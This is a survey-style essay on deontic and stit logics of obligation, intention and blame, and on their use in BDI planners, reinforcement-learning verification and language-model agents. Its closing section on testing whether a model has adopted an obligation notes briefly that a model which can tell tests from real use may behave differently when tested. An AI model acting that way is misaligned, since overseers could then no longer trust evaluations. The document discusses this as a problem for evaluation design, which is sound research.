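Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, build this into a third, belief-based ought. An agent has a belief-based obligation to see to it that φ if φ results from every choice with the highest expected value. An agent fully believes something if she gives it probability 1. In their example, from the film *The Verdict*, a patient's chart wrongly implies that his stomach is empty, so the anaesthetist gives him an anaesthetic that is deadly after a recent meal, and he dies. Objectively, she ought not to have given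 it, but based on her justified belief, she ought to have. They conclude that she caused the death but isn't culpable.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, reaches the same conclusion about the miners using a different system, Deontic Action Model Logic. Each possible world has a value. For each available action, the agent works out which worlds it would consider possible afterwards and averages their values, giving every world equal weight. O(α | φ), "the agent ought to do α, under condition φ", is true if φ holds after α and no alternative has a higher average. The average is 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so the agent ought to block neither.

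The logic can also explain a duty to inform. Alice, a doctor, has to choose between a drug that nearly always works but does nothing for patients with an allergy, and a drug that works 40% of the time for everyone. Her patient has the allergy. Her colleague Bethany knows this, but Alice doesn't. Alice gives both possibilities equal weight, so she expects the first drug to have a 50% chance of success and ought to give it. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, that chance drops to zero and Alice ought to give the other drug, so Bethany ought to tell her. Equal weights are unrealistic for an allergy, but the conclusion holds as long as an uninformed Alice thinks an allergy is less than 60% likely.

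Cignarale presents a proof that the logic is sound and complete. The method is to rewrite every formula containing O as an equivalent one without it, and then to rely on the known completeness of the logic that remains. One of the rewriting axioms is wrong as printed, however:

O(α | ¬φ) ↔ pre(α) ∧ ¬O(α | φ)

Here pre(α) is the precondition of α. The right-hand side omits the requirement that α have the highest average. Suppose φ is a contradiction, so ¬φ is a tautology. No action makes φ true, so O(α | φ) is false. The axiom then implies that every action whose precondition holds is obligatory, including blocking shaft A. Adding the missing requirement to the right-hand side makes the axiom true.

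### Degrees of culpability

These oughts depend on what agents know or believe when they choose. Legal responsibility can also depend on what they knew about their own act. Broersen starts from the levels of culpability in American criminal law, where someone may commit an offence purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Under strict liability, the offender's state of mind doesn't matter.

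Broersen represents these levels as different obligations, using Anderson's idea of a constant v for "some violation has occurred". Each obligation has the form

□(failure → [a]v)

so that any choice that counts as a failure brings about a violation. The obligations differ in what counts as a failure. With K for "the agent knows that", K[a]d means that the agent knowingly sees to it that the parcel arrives.

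| Failure | Meaning | Broersen's level |
|---|---|---|
| ¬[a]d | the robot doesn't ensure that the parcel arrives | strict liability |
| ¬K[a]d | it doesn't knowingly ensure this | recklessly |
| K¬[a]d | it knows that it isn't ensuring this | between recklessly and knowingly |
| K[a]¬d | it knowingly ensures that the parcel is late | knowingly |

Negligence is in the top row with strict liability because it depends on what a reasonable person would have known, not on what the agent knew.

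| What the robot does | ¬[a]d | ¬K[a]d | K¬[a]d | K[a]¬d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses an unlabelled lift button that happens to be right | kept | breached | kept | kept |
| Miscounts and leaves the parcel on the third floor | breached | breached | kept | kept |
| Leaves it on the shelf, hoping a clerk will take it | breached | breached | breached | kept |
| Locks it in a cupboard until one o'clock | breached | breached | breached | breached |

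An obligation can require acting knowingly, but it doesn't have to. If the task is to handle a parcel, most managers would be satisfied with the robot that guessed the right button. If the task is to make sure the fire doors are shut, it would be better to require the robot to act knowingly, because a robot that shuts the right door by luck may miss it tomorrow.

The label "recklessly" looks misplaced. In law, reckless people are aware of the risk they take, but the robot that miscounts the floors breaches the second obligation without being aware of any risk. The label fits K¬[a]d better, since the robot that relies on the clerk knows that the parcel may not arrive. Lawyers also have trouble separating recklessness from negligence. In a keynote abstract in Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021), *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the philosopher Marcia Baron recalls audience members objecting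 that her examples of negligence are really recklessness.

Broersen also considers agents that don't know the rules. If we replace [a]v with K[a]v, an agent breaches an obligation only if it knows that its choice is a violation. Under this definition, a robot that never received the manager's message hasn't breached any obligation.

### Breaching an obligation on purpose

Broersen left purpose for later work, and took it up in *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011). That paper distinguishes the choices an agent in fact makes, those it knows or believes it is making, and those it makes intentionally. Ramírez Abarca combines the three with oughts to define degrees of blame. Applied to a robot that ought to have delivered by noon, they are:

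| Blame | What is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | ¬d, and the robot could have ensured d | it miscounted the floors |
| Middle | it also knew that it wasn't ensuring d, and could knowingly have ensured d | it relied on a clerk who never came |
| High | it also intended not to ensure d | it left the parcel on the shelf to make it late |

If the lift and the ramp are both blocked, nobody can blame the robot. But requiring that it could *knowingly* have delivered assigns too little blame to some agents, as Ramírez Abarca acknowledges. Suppose one of two lifts works and the robot doesn't know which. It can't knowingly deliver, so its blame is low even if it stays on its charger out of spite. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) presents an earlier version without this condition, which gives the spiteful robot the highest degree of blame. That seems closer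 to the truth, since the robot could at least have tried a lift.

Blame also depends on which ought the agent failed to fulfil, and Ramírez Abarca assigns more blame for failing a subjective ought than an objective one. Someone who would get €10 for not betting, but bets anyway and wins, is therefore more to blame than someone who takes a safe €5 when the bet would have won.

The logic has trouble with side effects. Its intentions obey axiom K, and it also has the axiom □Kφ → Iφ, so an agent intends whatever it knows to be true regardless of its choice. The dental patient knows, whatever she chooses, that a filling would hurt, so by the second axiom she intends that if she has the filling, it hurts. She also intends to have the filling, so by axiom K she intends the pain, much as realism gave her the goal of pain in Cohen and Levesque's system. Likewise, a robot that knowingly holds up the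 people waiting for the lift would be causing the delay on purpose, and the logic could not distinguish the top two degrees of blame whenever an agent knew that its plan would lead to harm.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect depends on exactly this distinction. It sometimes permits an action with bad effects, provided that the agent neither intends them nor uses them to achieve the good ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalize it in their deontic cognitive event calculus, whose listed rules don't extend an intention to its consequences. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

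- It isn't forbidden.
- Its total utility, up to a chosen time, exceeds a threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also say informally that the agent should wish it didn't have to act, but they leave this out of the formal version because it requires counterfactual reasoning.

To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means.

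Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two cases in which a trolley is about to kill two people. The agent can save them by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill a third person, or, in the other case, by pushing the third person in front of it. Each death counts as −1, so either action has a net benefit of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5. Both actions also meet the conditions on prohibition and intention. The program then deletes the third person from each case. Switching still saves the two, so his death is a side effect and switching passes. Pushing fails because there is no one to push and the trolley hits the two.

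The test works for these cases, but its inventors admit that it is crude. Suppose the third person repaired the switch that morning. Deleting every formula about him also deletes the repair, so the trolley can no longer change tracks. By this test, his death then counts as a means, although it does nothing to save anyone.

An observer also can't tell whether a system complies with the doctrine just by watching what it does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, even if both have the same utilities and options. We can't infer intentions from utilities either, since most people would love to win a million dollars but don't intend to.

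An agent can also like an effect without intending it. The law chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* defines a side effect as one that the agent expects, and may even want, but doesn't act in order to bring about. A car that likes killing dogs, but swerves into one only to save a person, therefore doesn't intend the dog's death. To distinguish it from a car that swerves to kill the dog, we would need to know what each would have done if the road had been clear.

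### Can an obligation require an intention?

A manager might want the robot to deliver the parcel and also to intend to deliver it. In Ramírez Abarca's logic, the second demand adds nothing, because an agent objectively ought to intend something exactly when it already does. The proof uses three axioms, in which ⊙φ means "the agent objectively ought to have seen to it that φ" and ◇ means "on some history". The first is that an agent's intentions are the same whatever it chooses at that moment, and it knows them (I φ → □K I φ). The second is that whatever is settled is obligatory (□φ → ⊙φ), and the third is that ought implies can (⊙φ → ◇[a]φ).

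1. I φ → □I φ, since whatever an agent knows is true.
2. I φ → ⊙I φ, from 1, because what is settled is obligatory.
3. ⊙I φ → ◇I φ, because ought implies can.
4. ◇I φ → I φ, because by 1 an intention the agent has on one history is one it has on all of them.
5. ⊙I φ ↔ I φ, from 2, 3 and 4.

Because the logic fixes an agent's intentions before the agent chooses, the agent ought to intend exactly what it already intends, so it can never breach an obligation to intend something. Broersen's 2009 system suggests a solution, because its actions take effect in the next state. If we added intentions that could change from one state to the next, the robot could have an obligation at nine to see to it that at 9:01 it intends the delivery.

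People may not be able to form an intention on demand. In a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a mild poison the next afternoon. You keep the money even if you don't drink the poison. Most people find that they couldn't form the intention, because they know they will have no reason to drink. A robot that can write directly to its list of intentions could win the money by adding the intention before midnight and deleting it a minute after. But an intention deleted that quickly wouldn't help a manager who wants a parcel delivered.

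It is easier to make sense of rules against acting *with* a certain intention. We can extend Broersen's pattern to the most culpable level:

□((K[a]¬d ∧ I[a]¬d) → [a]v)

The robot breaches this obligation only if it makes the parcel late knowingly and on purpose. Even if the robot can't get rid of the spiteful intention, it can comply by delivering the parcel.

The doctrine of double effect can leave an agent with no permitted action. If a car that intends to kill dogs must hit either a dog or a person, it isn't allowed to hit the dog, because it intends the dog's death, or the person, because that would do more harm than good. An identical car with better intentions is allowed to hit the dog. Anyone in the road would want both cars to do the same thing. The conditions on prohibition and utility seem to be enough to choose the action here, and the intention to kill dogs is a reason to take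 the car off the road afterwards.

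## Can these logics specify and check the artificial agents now in use?

A designer can use these logics to program an agent with explicit beliefs, norms and intentions, or to verify an agent built in some other way, for instance by machine learning. Anyone can also use them to describe an agent from outside, ascribing beliefs and intentions to a system whose makers never programmed any.

### Norms that rank plans

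Many BDI programs respond to an event by choosing from a library of plans. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) added norms to this choice. In its architecture, ν-BDI, each norm has an activation condition and an expiration condition. When the agent's beliefs imply the activation condition, the program creates a particular obligation or prohibition, which it deletes once the beliefs imply the expiration condition.

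Before choosing, the program simulates each candidate plan on a copy of the agent's beliefs. It updates the norms after every action, counts the norms that the plan fulfils (f) and violates (v), and scores the plan:

utility = base utility + f × (value of fulfilling a norm) − v × (cost of violating one)

The base utility is what achieving the goal is worth, so an important goal can outweigh a violation.

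In the example, area 1 is flooding. The plan is to seal it off, evacuate the residents and send in an emergency crew, but sealing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the crew to come from areas 2 to 4. With a base utility of 0 and weights of 1, the options score as follows.

| Evacuate to | Send crew from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
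|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 or 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent therefore evacuates people to area 3 and sends the crew from area 4. But the only emergency worker in the example, Lee, is in area 3, so this plan sends nobody. The plan still gets the top score because the program checks whether it contains the required action, not whether the action has any effect. ν-BDI also allows obligations to bring about a state of affairs, and an obligation to make area 1 secure would have exposed the fault. The simulation assumes that every action succeeds, so the score for a parcel robot's plan would not reflect the chance that the lift fails.

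Norms in ν-BDI affect how an agent pursues its goals but don't give it new ones. If nothing prompts the parcel robot to consider a delivery, it has no delivery plans to rank, whatever the manager has obliged it to do. An earlier program by Meneguzzi and Michael Luck, Normative AgentSpeak, comes closer to giving an agent new goals, because it adds a new plan when an obligation comes into force. It handles prohibitions more crudely than ν-BDI, because it can suppress only a whole plan or very specific instances of one.

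Meneguzzi and colleagues tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation, but give no running times and leave a detailed analysis of its complexity to future work. They also suggest that few practical systems have used BOID because it lacked robust implementations, expressive rule languages made it slow, and designers found it hard to understand how large sets of rules would interact.

### Penalties of different sizes

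Every violation costs the same in ν-BDI's formula. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, give each rule its own penalty. On most roads in their traffic example, a driverless car pays 1 point for exceeding the speed limit by less than 10 mph (the first 5 are free), 2 points for 10 to 19 mph, and 3 points for anything more. A solver searches for the best plan. In an emergency it minimizes travel time first and penalties second, and otherwise it does the reverse. For one journey on a map of 14 locations, the results were:

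| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Route | four roads, ignoring a "Do not enter" sign | five roads, stopping for a school bus |
| Time | 30 units | 67 units |
| Penalty | 15 points | 0 points |

The emergency plan includes driving at 85 mph where the limit is 25. At 65 mph the car would have had the same travel time and the same penalty, because the model treats all speeds above 55 mph as equally fast and the maximum penalty is 3 points. The model therefore does not favour the lower speed. A designer who uses penalties has to make sure they keep rising as the behaviour gets worse.

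Some rules should hold no matter what the agent would gain by breaking them. Tummala and Inclezan assign a 50-point penalty to breaking the rules about pedestrians and school buses, and exclude every plan that incurs it, even in an emergency. This puts a fixed rule above the weights, as suggested earlier for the parcel robot. In a test with people crossing the road, their car stopped, while a car using the "risky" mode of Harders and Inclezan's earlier system drove on.

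Planning took under half a second in each of 14 tests in a building with nine rooms. The 13 traffic tests took 3.6 to 18.6 seconds, compared with less than 2 for the older system, which doesn't try to find the best speed. Tummala and Inclezan cut this to 2.6 to 6 seconds by having the program ignore rules about actions the car can't physically perform. Planning time depends heavily on the number of options. In the original version, raising the number of possible speeds from six to eight increased the average for non-emergency journeys from 4.2 to 9 seconds. These times are fine for choosing a route before setting off, but too slow for a car that must change its plan at a junction.

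### Checking what a machine has learned

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no library of plans. It learns from experience which actions earn the most reward, and the result is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, verify policies with Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, a probabilistic version of stit logic.

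The basic ought in this logic, like Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's belief-based ought, depends on which actions have the highest expected utility. A trained agent normally goes on following its policy, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a strategic obligation: the agent ought to ensure φ if every optimal policy, followed forever, guarantees φ. Here φ can itself be about probability, such as "the chance of never entering the playground is at least 75%". To check a strategic obligation, their program

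1. computes an optimal policy from the rewards,
2. deletes every action that this policy doesn't choose, so that only chance determines what happens next, and
3. uses an existing program called Storm to check whether φ holds in what remains.

They tried this on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. They report times for seven obligations, each of which took 21 to 25 seconds to check. Checking whether the agent had *some* policy that would guarantee φ took 47 to 63 seconds.

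The same program can check obligations that arise when another obligation is violated. In another test, a drone ought to reach a checkpoint, and if the wind blows it north instead, it ought to return to the start. The program checks the second obligation starting from where the drone would be after being blown north.

The policy that earns an agent the most reward may break a rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. The route with the most reward crosses a playground, which the designers want the drone to avoid with a probability of at least 0.75. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compute two gradients, which show how to adjust the policy to increase either the expected reward or the probability of compliance. They can follow the average of the two, or they can alternate, improving compliance when its probability is below the threshold and reward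 when it is above.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | near 0 | 142 |
| Average of the gradients | nearly 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradients | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The modified drone complies, but in this logic it still has no obligation to avoid the playground. Its obligations depend on which policies are optimal, and this depends on the rewards, which haven't changed. Designers can therefore check obligations to find out whether their rewards require the right behaviour. To find out whether the drone will comply, they have to check φ against the policy it follows.

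Permissions that depend on the past are another difficulty. The designers might let the drone take the short route across the playground only after a cargo inspection at the checkpoint. But its policy depends only on where it is now, so it can't take that route after an inspection without also taking it when it hasn't had one. Visiting the checkpoint therefore gains it nothing and has an expected utility below 40.

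In another experiment, agents explored 24 random maps while a "shield" blocked any action that would break a rule against collecting coins. Agents that learned only from rewards never broke the rule, but they didn't learn to follow it. Without the shield, their average probability of complying would have been below 0.2.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) continues this line of work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) instead makes obligations part of the agent, which infers them from a theory of reasons. A separate neural network learns to fulfil each obligation that calls for positive action. An engineer can then see which obligation led to an action, which is impossible when a single policy has learned everything.

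### Language models with a BDI program around them

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for an action and carries it out. The model has no component labelled "belief" or "intention", but the program around it can supply one. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats a structured plan or a queue of tool calls as the agent's intention. A plan proposed by the model becomes an intention only if it passes an "adoption filter", such as a feasibility check or a person's approval. The program then follows the plan unless something such as new evidence or a failed precondition triggers reconsideration. This is much like Bratman's account of intention, except that the commitment is in ordinary code and not in the model.

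The surrounding program can keep track of obligations too. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions as tokens called burdens, permits and embargoes, which both people and language-model agents can hold. If a supervisor passes the burden of a delivery to the parcel robot, the system records the transfer, so it is clear afterwards who had which obligation. But holding a burden corresponds to O d, not to G d, because the robot can hold one without acting on it.

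Another approach is to put the concepts into the model's instructions. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a formal vocabulary for mental states and compared its answers with and without it. In two of nine reasoning tests, the vocabulary helped the model find an inconsistency it had otherwise missed. In the other seven, it made no difference. One of the two inconsistencies was buying water filters while at work, which is debatable because people can order them online from their desks.

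GPT-4o also had to describe an agent whose banking app reports that someone named Ghadeh has requested $250. It wrote that the agent believes this, desires to pay Ghadeh and intends to. None of the 18 questions that guided the vocabulary's design is about obligations, so a request from outside turned into the agent's own desire. Castelfranchi objected to this in BDI models. The description is also circular, because the intention triggers the process that generates it. Even a perfect description would be about an imaginary agent, so it wouldn't show what GPT-4o itself intends.

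### Writing the rules down

All of these systems need somebody to state the rules, and real rules are hard to translate into logic. Lawniczak and Benzmüller, in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), list what a translation of the EU's AI law would have to include. For example, a provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system non-compliant must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty is a response to a breach, but it applies whenever the provider believes or has reason to believe there was one, even if there wasn't. Other duties fall on one organization because another has broken the rules. The translation would also have to cover exceptions, deadlines and vague terms such as "strictly necessary".

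Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded a few passages by hand in a proof assistant, a program that checks logical arguments. Standard deontic logic was enough for the article on prohibited practices, and a logic with conditional obligations handled selected duties that apply after a breach. To add agency, they tried a stit logic with time and obligation. The software couldn't find a model of it, probably because all of the logic's models are infinite, so it couldn't confirm that the encoding was consistent.

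A translation can also add rules by accident. To fit one example into the pattern of Chisholm's paradox, Lawniczak and Benzmüller wrote that if a system complies, its provider *must not* take corrective action. Somebody pointed out to them that "need not" might be better. A compliance checker built on the first version would flag a violation if a company improved a product that was already legal.

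OpenAI writes the rules for its models, the Model Spec, in prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior", but it isn't formal in the logician's sense. The company revised it in October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A "chain of command" sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them.

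This resembles Yamada's labelled obligations, with a ranking of the authorities added, but the two differ in what an instruction requires. The Spec is founded on "faithfulness to human intent", which means understanding what people are trying to achieve. Suppose the manager tells the robot to take the parcel to the fourth floor, and the robot then learns that the recipient has moved to the second. In Yamada's logic, the robot is still obliged to go to the fourth floor. A model that followed the Spec would consider what the manager wanted, and would probably take the parcel to the recipient or ask. This is closer to Castelfranchi's idea of adopting another agent's goal.

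Prose can therefore cover cases that nobody foresaw, but no program can compute what the Spec requires in a new case or prove that its values never conflict. Examples are supposed to help, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. BOID has the same problem, because if every agent type would deliver the parcel on a given morning, watching the robot that morning won't reveal its type.

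### Has the model adopted the obligation?

A specification states what a model should aim at, but the model's actual aims may differ. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Model Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Good behaviour doesn't establish that a model has the specified aims either, as the shielded agents showed.

Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot. On the definition developed earlier, it has adopted the obligation to deliver only if it would drop the goal on coming to believe that the obligation no longer held. One morning's log can't establish that. With software, though, an engineer can save the agent's state at ten o'clock and restart it as often as necessary, changing one thing each time. Each restart is like a branch in the tree of possible mornings. These changes would be a reasonable start:

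| Change at ten o'clock | What it tests | If the obligation is adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The lift fails but the ramp is free | whether the goal outlasts the plan | takes the ramp |
| The manager cancels the delivery | whether the goal depends on the obligation | stops |
| A colleague convincingly but falsely reports a cancellation | whether it depends on belief or on fact | stops |
| The robot learns that nobody will check | whether it only wants to avoid a penalty | delivers |
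| The command appears in different words | whether it responds to the meaning | delivers |

The first test might reflect the surrounding program more than the model. If a queue of tool calls drives the robot, the model may contribute nothing after nine o'clock. An engineer can delete the queue and see whether the model works out the plan again. If it doesn't, the commitment belongs to the system as a whole. That may be good enough for the manager, but an engineer who replaces the queue needs to know it.

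Even a model that rebuilds the plan may do so only because the manager's command is still in the text it reads at every step. This would still be a persistent goal under Cohen and Levesque's definition, but the goal could disappear on a long task, once the command no longer fits in the text the model can read.

The tests also depend on the model being unable to tell them from real deliveries. If it can, they show only how it behaves during tests. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't avoid this problem, since an answer like "because the manager told me to" is another output, and an engineer would need the same experiments to check whether it is true.

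The five changes can be combined to give 32 different mornings. A language model's answers are partly random, so each morning needs many runs, and 100 runs of each makes 3,200 for one obligation. The results are frequencies, but the logical definition is all or nothing, so somebody has to decide how reliably the agent must respond to count as having adopted the obligation. That threshold depends on the agent's task, since ignoring one cancellation in twenty is tolerable in a robot that delivers parcels but not in one that shreds files.
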